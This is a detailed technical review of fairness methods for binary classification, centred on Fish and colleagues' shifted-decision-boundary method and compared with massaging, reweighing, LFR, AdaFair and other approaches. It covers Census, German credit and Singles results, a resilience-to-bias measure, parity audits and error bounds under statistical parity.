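Massaging originally used a ranking. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, first train a ranker, such as a naive Bayes classifier, to estimate each person's chance of a positive label. They then list the members of S with negative labels from the highest estimate down, and the other people with positive labels from the lowest estimate up. Next they swap labels in pairs, raising the person at the top of the first list and lowering the person at the top of the second, until the gap in the training labels is zero. The number of pairs is

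M = gap × (size of S) × (size of the rest) / (size of the whole sample)

In their example, four of five male job applicants have positive labels and two of five women do, so M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. They change the label of the woman with an estimate of 40% to positive and that of the man with an estimate of 69% to negative. For the whole Census file, M is about 2,105. Each promotion comes with a demotion, so the number of positive labels does not change. SDB, by contrast, only adds acceptances. For a classifier that selected at the Census base rates, it would add about 3,150 acceptances to the existing 11,689, an increase of 27%, which a university with a fixed number of places couldn't offer.

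SDB also uses a ranking, because its confidence score is one, but it doesn't need a separate ranking that someone supplies or a second model learns. Kamiran and Calders had already described separate cut-offs for the two groups and tested them on the Census data with three types of classifier. The cut-offs did considerably better than random changes, but Kamiran and Calders rejected the idea for practical use because they did not want a classifier to use group membership when making a decision. Fish and colleagues extended the approach to boosting and support vector machines and gave it an error bound.

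Kamiran and Calders also proposed reweighing, which uses neither a ranking nor a metric. It leaves the labels unchanged and gives each record a weight. To get the weight, they take the frequency that the record's combination of group and label would have if group and label were independent, and divide it by the actual frequency. On the Census data, a high-earning woman gets a weight of about 2.19 and a high-earning man about 0.79. In the weighted data, women and men have exactly the same rate of high earners. In their experiments, reweighing kept accuracy high but gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than massaging with a ranker.

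Re-encoding people is a more radical kind of pre-processing. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) replace each person's attributes with a set of probabilities of belonging to each of K prototypes, which are invented typical individuals. The closer a person is to a prototype, the higher the probability. Their method, LFR, places the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype, the loss of information about people's attributes, and the error in predicting labels. If the groups' average probabilities are equal for every prototype, their average predictions are equal too, because each prediction is an average of the prototypes' scores weighted by the person's probabilities.

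LFR relies on distances between people and prototypes, but it learns from the data how much each attribute should count. Researchers still use it as a benchmark. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared several methods on artificial records designed to protect privacy and found that LFR changed the data more heavily than the other pre-processing methods and enforced parity strongly.

### Results on the Census data

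Fish and colleagues tested SDB and the baselines on three datasets. They randomly split each dataset into training, model selection and test sets, and averaged the results of ten runs. Each cell in the table gives the label error on the Census data in per cent, followed by the size of the parity gap in percentage points.

| Learner | No adjustment | SDB | Random relabelling | Random massaging | Fair weak learning |
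|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 15.3 / 18.6 | 18.2 / 0.1 | 20.8 / 0.9 | 18.6 / 3.8 | 18.6 / 6.8 |
| Logistic regression | 14.8 / 19.7 | 18.0 / 0.6 | 20.8 / 0.4 | 18.1 / 2.6 | – |
| Support vector machine | 14.7 / 16.9 | 18.7 / 0.4 | 20.1 / 0.5 | 17.4 / 8.0 | – |

SDB nearly eliminates the gap for all three learners and raises the error by three to four points. Random relabelling closes the gap about as well, but raises the error by five to six points. AdaBoost beats the constant classifier by 8.6 points when unadjusted, 5.7 with SDB and 3.2 with random relabelling. Random massaging and fair weak learning close only part of the gap, so their errors aren't directly comparable with SDB's.

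The added error also shows how well each method picked the women it promoted. With AdaBoost, both methods promote a number of women equal to about 6% of everyone in the data. SDB adds 2.9 points of error, which implies that roughly a quarter of the women it promoted had the positive label. Random relabelling adds 5.5 points, which implies about one in twenty. Kamiran and Calders' formula for the error added by random changes predicts only 4.3 points. It assumes that the changed answers were as accurate as the rest, but few women in the Census data have high incomes, so refusals of women are unusually accurate.

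Fish and colleagues also copied results from earlier papers, because they could not get the programs. LFR had an error of 23.0% and a gap of 0.2 points, which looks hardly better than answering no to everybody. But Zemel and colleagues defined error as the average distance between the label and the predicted probability. By that measure, giving a high earner a 0.8 chance of high income counts as a fifth of an error, although rounding would make the answer correct. Zemel and colleagues' version of plain logistic regression also had an error above 20%, compared with 14.8% in the table, so LFR's error cannot be reliably compared with SDB's.

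The other copied result is a stronger challenge. DADT, a decision tree that takes the parity gap into account when choosing splits, had an error of 16.0%, about two points lower than SDB's, and a gap of 0.9 points. Fish and colleagues reply that DADT's gap varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.015, and that SDB's deviations were at least ten times smaller. Their own table contradicts the second claim, listing SDB's deviations as 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011. Part of DADT's lead may come from a better starting point, since an unadjusted decision tree had an error of about 14% in Kamiran and Calders's experiments. Still, the DADT result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Fair boosting*, a companion paper on AdaBoost and the Census data, that SDB outperforms the state of the art.

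### Results on two smaller datasets

The German credit data describe 1,000 bank customers, of whom 699 are good credit risks. The protected group is the young, with a cut-off at age 25. Of the young customers, 59% are good risks, compared with 72% of the older ones. The Singles data come from a marketing survey and cover 3,653 unmarried people. The task is to predict whether household income exceeds $25,000, and the protected attribute is gender. About 34% of people have the positive label, and the rates for men and women differ by 9.8 points. A classifier that always predicted the more common label would have an error of 30.1% on the German data and 34% on Singles.

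| Dataset and learner | No adjustment | SDB | Random relabelling | Random massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, AdaBoost | 26.0 / 26.2 | 27.5 / 0.3 | 24.3 / 3.8 | 26.4 / 3.9 |
| German, logistic regression | 25.4 / 13.8 | 26.9 / 1.4 | 26.6 / 1.0 | 26.3 / 2.0 |
| German, support vector machine | 28.2 / 8.9 | 29.8 / 2.7 | 27.8 / 7.3 | 30.0 / 4.5 |
| Singles, AdaBoost | 26.9 / 9.7 | 29.9 / 1.4 | 30.9 / 21.2 | 28.6 / 1.8 |
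| Singles, logistic regression | 27.4 / 14.7 | 27.5 / 0.3 | 31.3 / 30.3 | 29.7 / 7.3 |
| Singles, support vector machine | 27.2 / 5.5 | 27.2 / 1.1 | 27.9 / 14.6 | 28.8 / 2.6 |

On the German data, SDB has no clear advantage over random relabelling, which even lowers AdaBoost's error. An earlier version of massaging with a ranker reached 27.6% error with a gap of 3.3 points. Fish and colleagues consider the dataset too small to support a conclusion, which seems right. The published rates imply that only 120 to 200 of the customers are in the protected group. If a third of them were in the test set, changing the prediction for one of them would move the gap by about two points.

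SDB needs confidence scores that differ between people, because a shifted cut-off can't otherwise pick out the doubtful refusals. On the German data, a support vector machine with the Gaussian kernel, which the researchers had used on the other datasets, overfitted and gave nearly everyone the same confidence, so they switched to a simpler linear kernel.

Several of the published figures look like mistakes. Logistic regression with SDB on Singles and AdaBoost with SDB on German have the same reported error (0.2745), gap (0.0034) and resilience to random bias (0.8596). Their standard deviations also match, except for one that is 0.640 in one place and 0.064 in the other. The resilience figure is in line with the other German results but more than twice as high as any other on Singles, so someone probably copied the German entry into the Singles table. Fish and colleagues' finding that logistic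 regression with SDB is the best method on Singles rests on this entry.

Random relabelling is also supposed to close the gap, but on Singles it more than doubles the gap for every learner. The paper reports gaps without their sign, so the table doesn't show which group had the higher rate. A sign error in the program is a plausible explanation, because promoting people in the group that already had the higher rate would have nearly doubled the gap.

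Some of the standard deviations can't be right either. For the unadjusted support vector machine on the Census data, the standard deviation of the error is 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is what computer rounding produces when all the values are identical, but ten different random splits would not give identical errors. For random massaging with logistic regression on the German data, the gap averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 57.

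Without the suspect entry, the Singles results are mixed. SDB doesn't raise the support vector machine's error, but it raises AdaBoost's by three points. For AdaBoost, random massaging achieves nearly the same gap with less error, and fair weak learning halves the gap to 4.6 points without raising error. The evidence that SDB beats its baselines therefore comes mainly from the Census data.

### What later boosting methods changed

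When few people have positive labels, as in many fairness datasets, a classifier can reject almost everyone and still have a low label error. *AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) therefore used balanced error, the average of the error rates among people with positive labels and people with negative labels. On the Census data, rejecting everyone gives a label error of 23.9% but a balanced error of 50%.

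AdaFair is a version of AdaBoost that corrects unfairness during training. The 2019 version aimed at equalized odds, and *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2022) added a version for statistical parity. After each round, this version measures the parity gap in the combined vote of all the rules so far. If the gap is 0.15 at the expense of women, AdaFair multiplies the weight of the women whom the latest rule got wrong by 1.15, on top of the increase AdaBoost already gives everyone that rule got wrong. After training, AdaFair keeps the number of rules that minimises the sum of balanced error and parity gap.

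AdaFair measures the gap of the whole vote, so it avoids the weakness of fair weak learning, which looks at one rule at a time. Iosifidis and colleagues also tried a version that considered only the latest rule. Its parity gap on the Census data was 31 points wider than the full method's, and its corrections swung widely from round to round.

They then compared AdaFair with AdaBoost plus SDB on four datasets, with up to 200 rounds instead of 20. On the Census data, AdaFair's parity gap was only slightly smaller, but its balanced accuracy was 5 points higher. Its balanced accuracy was 10 points higher on both a bank's marketing data and a second, much larger census file. On that larger file, its parity gap was also 4 points smaller, so SDB must have left a gap of at least 4 points, even though Iosifidis and colleagues had tuned its cut-off on separate validation data.

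AdaFair leads in balanced accuracy partly because it chose its number of rules by balanced error, while SDB minimises ordinary label error. On the bank data, the two had similar ordinary accuracy. The fourth dataset, on rearrests in Broward County, Florida, is an odd test of either method because the positive label means that someone was arrested again. Women have that label less often than men, so both methods close the gap by predicting rearrest for more women, which does not benefit them.

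Shifted cut-offs remained in use after AdaFair, and *CAFP* (2026) counts separate thresholds for each group among the most widely used post-processing methods. The reject option classifier, which *The more the merrier* (2025) describes in a study of credit scoring, is similar. Among people whose estimated chance of a positive label lies within a band around one half, it accepts those in S and refuses the others. It can therefore narrow the gap with fewer extra acceptances than SDB, but it refuses some people outside S who would otherwise have been accepted.

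The largest test of post-processing supports the strategy behind SDB, though it equalised error rates between groups, not selection rates. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) trained more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks and measured the accuracy lost at each level of fairness. In every task, adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model matched the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that any method achieved.

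## Does it matter which individuals are moved?

SDB and random relabelling reach parity on the Census data by promoting about the same number of women, but SDB chooses them by confidence score rather than at random. The case for SDB therefore depends on whether it chooses better candidates. Fish and colleagues point out that SDB needs no ranking of individuals. Nobody has to supply one, but SDB ranks people by scores that come from labels Fish and colleagues assume to be biased.

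### When a biased score still gives the right order

A score can be biased and still rank the members of a group correctly. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) gives an example in which men and women have the same schooling and, at each level of schooling, the same ability. Because of past discrimination, a trained model gives each woman 90% of the score of a man with the same schooling. With a single cut-off of 0.5, a woman gets a yes only if her chance of a high income would be above 0.556 in a fair world, while a man needs 0.5. But the women are still in the right order, because their scores have all shrunk by the same factor, so lowering their cut-off to 0.45 removes the bias. SDB would find that cut-off without knowing the size of the bias, because in this example fair treatment gives men and women equal selection rates.

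Goethals and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs can reproduce every optimal fair decision if and only if the biased score never ranks two members of the same group in the wrong order. The proof assumes an ideal learner, so the score differs from the truth only because of bias.

The condition fails if discrimination affects some women more than others. Suppose it cuts mothers' scores to 70% of their fair value and other women's to 95%. A mother with a fair chance of 0.60 then scores 0.42, and a childless woman with a fair chance of 0.50 scores 0.475. A cut-off between the two scores accepts only the childless woman, although she is the weaker candidate. SDB could then reach exact parity between men and women while rejecting many of the women whose labels were most biased against them.

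We can't tell from the data which kind of bias is present, because the labels are the only evidence of who deserved a yes. Anyone who uses SDB to correct biased labels therefore assumes that past discrimination left the order within the group roughly intact. Different learners may also rank the refused women differently.

### What a metric would add

This is still a weaker assumption than individual fairness needs. The score is a by-product of training, so no regulator or civil rights organisation has to draw it up or defend it. SDB also uses less information than a metric contains. It would promote the same women if their scores changed but their order didn't. Unlike a metric, it doesn't require judging whether a woman who scores −0.05 is as good a candidate as a man who scores 0.05.

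SDB avoids the comparison by using parity to decide it. If the selection rate is 20%, the woman at the 80th percentile of women and the man at the 80th percentile of men are both at the cut-off, whatever their scores. This is the right result only if the groups are equally qualified, and we can't determine that from the score.

Like any hard cut-off, SDB also separates people who are nearly identical. With a shift of λ = 0.12, it accepts a woman who scores −0.119 and refuses one who scores −0.121.

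Very small disturbances can decide such cases. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a language model classify 204,204 records from four public tasks, including income and mortgage lending. They kept the model, records and cut-offs fixed and changed only how precisely the hardware multiplied numbers. Coarser arithmetic flipped 41 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another. The reported overlap implies that only about 22 people were in both sets, so for the others, whether the decision flipped depended on the chip. The flips were rare, at about one in 5,000 decisions, and changes of this kind did not alter the conclusion of any planned fairness test on unweighted data.

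A random cut-off would treat the two women more alike. If the decision-maker drew λ uniformly at random between 0.07 and 0.17, their chances would be 51% and 49%. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies procedures of this general kind, which draw one deterministic classifier from a family so that similar people have similar chances before the draw.

### Why label error and the parity gap are not enough

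Fish and colleagues compare random relabelling to giving a raise to a random group of women in order to close a pay gap. Average pay would match, but the raises would have nothing to do with anyone's work. Yet random relabelling did better than many earlier methods on both error and parity. On the German credit data with logistic regression, it narrowly beat SDB on both.

Error and the parity gap contain little information about who was promoted. If a method promotes k refused women and g of them have a positive label, the number of errors changes by k − 2g. Promoting any other k refused women, g of them with positive labels, would produce the same error and parity gap. When most people have positive labels, a lottery can easily produce the same g as a careful selection.

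The two methods do differ in label error on the Census data, where SDB promoted far more women with positive labels. But this is evidence for SDB only to the extent that we trust the labels. If a hiring manager wrongly rejected good applicants, a method can lower its error by rejecting them too.

### Resilience to random bias

To get around this, Fish and colleagues add a bias of their own, so that they know what the labels were before it. Their measure, resilience to random bias (RRB), works as follows:

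1. Toss a fair coin for each person and record the result as a new attribute b, which is 0 or 1.
2. Treat the people with b = 0 as the protected group, and change each positive label among them to negative with probability η.
3. Train the learner on the altered labels, with its method for closing the parity gap.
4. Count how often the resulting classifier h accepts people with b = 0 whose original label was positive.

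In symbols,

RRB = Pr[h(x, b) = 1 | b = 0 and the original label of x is 1]

RRB is based on the idea that a fair learner should recover the original labels despite the bias. However, the formula covers everyone in the disfavoured half whose original label was positive, including the roughly 80% who kept that label when η = 0.2, the value Fish and colleagues used. RRB therefore depends heavily on how well the learner finds positives in general. It also doesn't penalise accepting the wrong people, so a classifier that accepted everybody would get a perfect score of 1.

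The table gives the averages over ten runs.

| Dataset and learner | No adjustment | Random relabelling | Random massaging | SDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, AdaBoost | 0.437 | 0.466 | 0.441 | 0.546 |
| Census, logistic regression | 0.465 | 0.470 | 0.428 | 0.540 |
| Census, support vector machine | 0.270 | 0.282 or 0.293 | 0.255 | 0.317 |
| German, AdaBoost | 0.677 | 0.863 | 0.697 | 0.860 |
| German, logistic regression | 0.307 | 0.856 | 0.674 | 0.869 |
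| German, support vector machine | 0.676 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.862 |

On the Census data, RRB distinguishes random relabelling from SDB, as Fish and colleagues hoped. With AdaBoost, random relabelling recovered about 5% of the true positives that the unadjusted classifier had missed, while SDB recovered about 19%. This difference is several times the variation between runs. Logistic regression gives a similar result. The support vector machine scores low with every method, which Fish and colleagues attribute to overfitting the random bias.

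On the German data, RRB barely separates SDB from random relabelling. Random relabelling is slightly ahead for AdaBoost, and SDB leads by only 0.012 for logistic regression, where the standard deviations are above 0.04. The difference is clear only for the support vector machine. This is probably because 70% of the German customers have positive labels. With AdaBoost, at least two in five of the people refused in the disfavoured half must have had a positive original label, compared with about 15% on the Census data, so overturning refusals at random corrects many wrong ones. AdaBoost's results on the Singles data are just as close, at 0.400 for random relabelling and 0.403 for SDB. Fish and colleagues write that RRB distinguishes SDB from the naive methods where error and parity don't. The German data are the main case where error and parity fail to distinguish them, and RRB mostly fails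 there too.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The summary table gives the support vector machine with random relabelling an RRB of 0.282 on the Census data, and the detailed table gives 0.293. With the higher figure, SDB's lead shrinks to about one standard deviation. For fair weak learning, the two tables give 0.517 and 0.432. The first figure would put it close behind SDB and the second below unadjusted AdaBoost, so we can't say whether fair weak learning helps.

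### What a test with random bias can show

Random bias suits SDB unusually well. Suppose an ideal learner trains on the altered labels with η = 0.2. For a person in the disfavoured half whose true chance of a positive label is p, it estimates 0.8p, so without adjustment it accepts that person only when p is at least 0.625. Multiplying by 0.8 leaves everyone in that half in the same order, and the two halves are equally qualified on average because a coin toss assigns people to them. Equalising selection rates therefore lowers the disfavoured half's cut-off on the estimate from 0.5 to 0.4, which corresponds to p = 0.5, so SDB recovers exactly the classifier the learner would have produced without the bias.

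The test thus guarantees two conditions that are uncertain in real applications: discrimination did not reorder the group, and the groups deserve equal selection rates. A high RRB shows that a method works when both hold. It couldn't reveal the problem with the mothers, because the coin toss gives every positive label in the disfavoured half the same risk of being flipped. The coin toss is also unrelated to anything else about a person, whereas sex in the Census file is related to occupation and marital status, so a learner that ignores sex can still pick up bias through them.

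Fish and colleagues present RRB only as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method which can't handle such mild bias is unlikely to handle worse. They also suggest adapting it to forms of bias that social scientists have studied. A version that removed positive labels mainly from one part of the group would be a much more demanding test of SDB.

*Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) tests methods on training labels with added bias, at average amounts from 0.1 to 0.5. As the bias grew, two standard fairness methods became less fair and their F1 scores fell. F1 combines how many positives a classifier finds with how many of its acceptances are right. Methods for learning from noisy labels kept a steadier F1. A single test at η = 0.2 may therefore not predict how a method behaves under heavier bias. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) reports that plain logistic regression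 stayed relatively stable under added bias and was often fairer than many of the fair classifiers. So some of a method's apparent resilience may come from the learner it is built on.

### Reshuffling within groups

SDB keeps the order of people within each group, but many other methods don't. Goethals and colleagues trained a neural network on each of five datasets, applied seven methods for reducing bias, and compared how the original and adjusted scores ranked people. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of people that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means half of the pairs have swapped order.

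Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier against a second network that learns to predict people's sex from the classifier's output. On the Census data, its tau among women was 0.78, meaning that it reversed the order of about 11% of all pairs of women. Many women therefore fell behind others they had previously outranked, although the purpose was to help women as a group. The Meta Fair Classifier, which builds the fairness criterion into training, had a tau of 0.64, with 18% of pairs reversed. LFR had a tau of 0.002, so its ranking of the women was essentially unrelated to the original one.

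A new order may be an improvement. Goethals and colleagues checked how often a randomly chosen woman with a positive label ranked above a randomly chosen woman with a negative one. She did so 81.1% of the time with the original network, 83.4% with adversarial debiasing and 50.1% with LFR, which is no better than chance. This check relies on the labels, so Goethals and colleagues had to assume they were correct. If the labels are biased within the group, a fairer order could in principle score worse.

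Two of the more extreme results probably don't reflect the methods. LFR ran with default settings and accepted only 0.5% of people in the Census data, so it reached parity in the same trivial way as the Indian-origin classifier. On data about American law students, the Meta Fair Classifier almost exactly reversed the original order. This suggests that someone mixed up the two labels, because reversing the scores would make them nearly as accurate as the original network's. Goethals and colleagues instead take the result as a sign of how random the effects can be.

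Methods that set a separate cut-off for each group had a tau of 1 by construction. One other post-processing method also left the scores unchanged, but it flips answers at random within each group until it reaches its target, so a low-scoring woman can get a yes while a high-scoring one gets a no. Goethals and colleagues conclude that reordering people makes sense only if there is bias within the groups, and that otherwise separate cut-offs are best. But a classifier without access to group membership can't use separate cut-offs and can hardly avoid reordering some people.

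### Different methods move different people

Two methods can reach the same parity gap and the same accuracy by changing the outcomes of different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured how often this happens. For each of five datasets they trained an unadjusted neural network, then applied five methods for reaching parity, which they tuned to similar accuracy and parity where they could. They recorded everyone whose prediction differed from the original network's, and repeated the exercise ten times. The results for the Census data were:

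| Method | Average share of people changed | Share changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reject option | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| LFR | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| EGR | 18.9% | 0.1% |

Separate cut-offs, the method most similar to SDB, changed the decision for the fewest people, and nearly always for the same ones. EGR (exponentiated gradient reduction), which imposes parity during training, changed it for more than twice as many, but almost nobody's decision changed in every run. A consistent choice can still be unfair, since a score with the same bias in every run will pass over the same women each time. But if EGR refused a woman, it would be hard to give her an explanation that still held after the model was retrained.

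On the Census data, over 37% of EGR's changes and 15% of LFR's widened the gap, turning a woman's yes into a no or a man's no into a yes. EGR's affected about 7% of everyone in the data. Krco and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may have been necessary to keep accuracy high. But a classifier that uses separate cut-offs can reach similar accuracy and parity with far fewer changes.

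Krco and colleagues also report that, of all the people whom at least one method changed, fewer than 9% were changed by every method. This figure can overstate how much the methods disagree, because a single method that changes few people is enough to make it low. On a dataset of credit card customers, the reject option changed 0.4% of people and EGR changed 18.4%, so the overlap could not have been much above 2% even if the methods had agreed as much as possible. On the Census data, the overlap could have been as high as 45%, so the low figure there does show real disagreement.

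LFR also accepted more people than the reject option at similar parity on the Census data, about 17% compared with about 9%. In Goethals and colleagues' experiments, which used default settings, LFR accepted 0.5% and the reject option 39%. A person's chance of being accepted under the reject option therefore depends heavily on settings that would not appear in a report of accuracy and parity.

### Arbitrary choices among equally good models

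Some of this disagreement is unrelated to parity, because many classifiers can have almost the same accuracy and still give different answers about particular people. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) calculated whose answers are most susceptible to this. If a person's true chance of a positive label is p, reversing the best classifier's answer for that person adds |2p − 1| expected errors, which is very little when p is close to one half. Dai and colleagues considered every set of answers whose expected accuracy is within some tolerance of the best.

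With a tolerance of two percentage points, a typical member of this collection reverses 12% of the best classifier's answers on the German data, 7% on the Census data and 5% on a set of health records. Reversals are most common near the cut-off, where the collection splits almost evenly on a person's answer. A larger tolerance also makes reversal possible for people further from the cut-off. On the German data, at the largest tolerance tested, anyone with a chance between 0.1 and 0.9 faced a real possibility of reversal.

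Dai and colleagues show that the optimal method for reaching parity also starts with the people nearest the cut-off, promoting the strongest refused members of one group and demoting the weakest accepted members of the other. Each change in the smaller group moves that group's selection rate further, so the method changes proportionally more of its members. On the German data, with women as the protected group, it reversed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, whereas a random classifier of the same accuracy reversed 6.2% and 5.1%. Dai and colleagues describe this as a greater exposure of women to arbitrary decisions. But the women's reversals are all promotions, so those with grounds to complain are the women just below the new cut-off and the men who were demoted.

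Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show that methods that aim only for group fairness and accuracy can make predictions for the same person vary more from one model to another. They propose combining several models to make predictions more consistent.

The disagreement can be milder in practice, because the collection that Dai and colleagues study includes sets of answers that no ordinary learner would produce. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained 78 simple scoring models on records of people released from prisons in Catalonia. The models had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, though they gave very different weights to the same facts. Two models drawn at random agreed on about 91% of the people in the test data,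 and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The disagreements again lay mostly near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo aimed for equalized odds, so the result may not carry over to parity, which can require changes much further from the cut-off.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This method was 71.2% accurate on the test data and missed 31% of reoffenders, while the average scoring model trained without the fairness search was 64.6% accurate and missed 17%. The equivalent for loans or jobs would be to accept anyone whom at least one good model accepts.

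These findings partly justify SDB. If the answer for people near the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, a woman who narrowly missed it has a good claim to one of the extra acceptances, and the men lose nothing. On the Census data, though, only about a quarter of the women whom SDB promoted had positive labels. If the labels are roughly right, SDB had to promote women well below the cut-off to reach parity. If the labels are badly wrong, many of these women may have deserved acceptance, but there is also less reason to trust the order in which SDB chose them.

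### Passing a parity audit

An outside auditor usually has less information than these researchers did. In the typical audit that *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes, the auditor submits data about a set of people to a firm's system and calculates the parity gap from the answers, without seeing the model, its code or its training data.

The verdict can also change without any dishonesty. Zhang and Chu audited a larger language model that predicted whether people were employed, and allowed a parity gap of up to 5 points between men and women. At full precision, the model failed with a gap of 5.7 points. In a compressed format that firms use to save computing power, it passed with a gap of 4.2 points. But the compressed version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and when they held the number selected fixed, it failed. The changes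 were within sampling error.

A dishonest firm could show the auditor a compliant classifier and later deploy a different one that gives the same answers for the people in the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, prove that a larger audit limits how far the firm can later depart from parity, but does not prevent it from departing unless the audit covers nearly everyone whose answer the firm would want to change. Their proof allows the firm to use any classifier, and the departures were smaller in their experiments with ordinary learners.

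## How much accuracy must be given up?

When two groups have different base rates, any classifier that satisfies exact parity must get some labels wrong. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that such a classifier's label error in S plus its label error outside S is at least the difference between the two base rates. On the Census data, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.45 percentage points. These are errors against the recorded labels, which may be biased.

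### The minimum for any classifier

A classifier's error on a group is at least the difference between the group's selection rate and its base rate, the share of its members with a positive label. If 30 of a group's 100 members have a positive label and the classifier selects 20 people, it must miss at least 10 of the 30, so its error is at least 10%. More generally, let b be the base rate and r the selection rate. The share of the group wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly refused is r − b. The error is the sum of these two shares, so it is at least |r − b|.

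Under exact parity, r is the same in both groups. If T again stands for everyone outside S, then

error in S + error in T ≥ |r − b_S| + |b_T − r| ≥ |b_T − b_S|

The last step uses the triangle inequality, by which the distances from r to the two base rates add up to at least the difference between those rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the bound covers every learner and every way of re-encoding people before training. The bound also means that at least one group has an error of at least half the difference, and that half is 9.7 points on the Census data.

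The bound can't be improved in general. In Zhao and Gordon's extreme example, everyone in one group has a positive label and nobody in the other does. A classifier that accepts everyone has an error of 0% in the first group and 100% in the second. The two errors add up to 100 points, exactly the difference in base rates.

Overall label error weights each group by its share of the population, p_S or p_T, so it is at least

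p_S × |r − b_S| + p_T × |r − b_T|

Under statistical parity, the overall error can be lowest when r, the share of each group predicted positive, equals the larger group's base rate, because moving r away from it adds more error in the larger group than it removes in the smaller one. The overall error is therefore at least the smaller group's share times the difference in base rates. For the Census data, this is 0.3315 × 0.1945, or about 6.4%.

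These errors come from giving a positive label to the roughly 3,150 extra women needed for the rates to match. A classifier that had access to every label would make the fewest errors by accepting these women and all the high earners. Rejecting about 6,350 high-earning men instead would give an error of 13.0%. Swapping the labels of 2,105 pairs of people, as massaging does in the training data, would give an error of 8.6%.

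The overall minimum error can be low even when the error rate for a small group is high. If women made up 1% of the file, the overall minimum would be 0.19%, but a classifier that reached it would misclassify 19.45% of the women. Partly for this reason, Zhao and Gordon add the two groups' errors without weighting them by group size.

### What imperfect classifiers lose

Under the bound, any classifier that satisfies parity must get at least 6.4% of the Census labels wrong. This minimum applies to total error, including errors the learner would make without parity. Unadjusted learners already get about 15% of the labels wrong, so the bound alone doesn't force them to make more errors. In the 2016 experiments, SDB added three to four percentage points of error, less than the 6.4 points a perfect predictor would lose.

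Parity can also increase an imperfect classifier's error by more than the bound. Suppose S and T are equally large and 60% of each group have a positive label. The available attributes determine every label in S but carry no information about labels in T, so each member of T has a 0.6 chance of a positive label. The most accurate classifier accepts 60% of S, without error, and all of T, with an error of 40%. These acceptance rates differ only because the attributes are more informative about S. The base rates are equal, so the bound is zero, but parity still increases the error. Refusing 40% of T achieves parity with the least added error. Each refusal adds 0.2 expected errors, so the overall error rises from 20% to 24%.

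Zhao and Gordon measured the loss of accuracy on a version of the Census data with 45,222 records. They used adversarial debiasing, in which a second network predicted sex from the first network's internal representation of each person, and varied the penalty on the first network when the second succeeded. The table gives percentages, with the gap in percentage points. The separate errors for men and women are calculated from the sums and differences that Zhao and Gordon published.

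| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 19.5 | 8.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 19.7 | 8.1 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 23.6 | 12.4 | 2.8 |

Without the penalty, the two groups' errors already added up to 27.5 points, above the minimum of 19.7 for these records. A penalty weight of 5 removed most of the gap and raised overall error by less than one point, with women's error rising more than men's.

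Parity explains little of the error added in the last row, although Zhao and Gordon take the results as confirmation of their theory. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points. Changing the first classifier's answers for 0.4% of women would have narrowed the gap just as much and added at most 0.13 points of error, so the rest of the increase comes from the training method.

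### The most accurate rule under parity

To tell how much accuracy is lost to parity itself rather than to a poor method, we need to know the lowest error that any classifier can reach at a given parity gap. Zeng and colleagues derived the classifier that reaches it, assuming that we know each person's true chance η of a positive label. Without a fairness constraint, the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts everyone whose η is above 1/2, and reversing its decision about a person adds |2η − 1| expected errors.

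Suppose the cut-off in S has already fallen to c_S. Raising the selection rate in S by one more percentage point means accepting another 1% of S, which is p_S × 1% of the population. Each of these people adds 1 − 2c_S errors, so closing the gap by a point this way costs p_S(1 − 2c_S) points of label error. Closing it by raising the cut-off c_T in the other group costs p_T(2c_T − 1) points. If these prices differed, we could save errors by closing more of the gap in the cheaper group and less in the other. At the optimum, both must equal the same price t, which gives

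c_S = 1/2 − t/(2p_S) and c_T = 1/2 + t/(2p_T)

The two cut-offs fit into a single rule, which accepts a person when

η > 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a)

where a is 0 for members of S and 1 for everyone else, and p_a is that group's share of the population. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, give the cut-offs in this form. One corollary in their earlier paper drops the 2 from 2p_a, although the theorem it comes from includes it.

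This rule minimises label error plus t times the parity gap, separately for each person, so no other classifier with the same gap can make fewer errors. Such a classifier would have a total below the minimum. Zeng and colleagues base their proof on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms.

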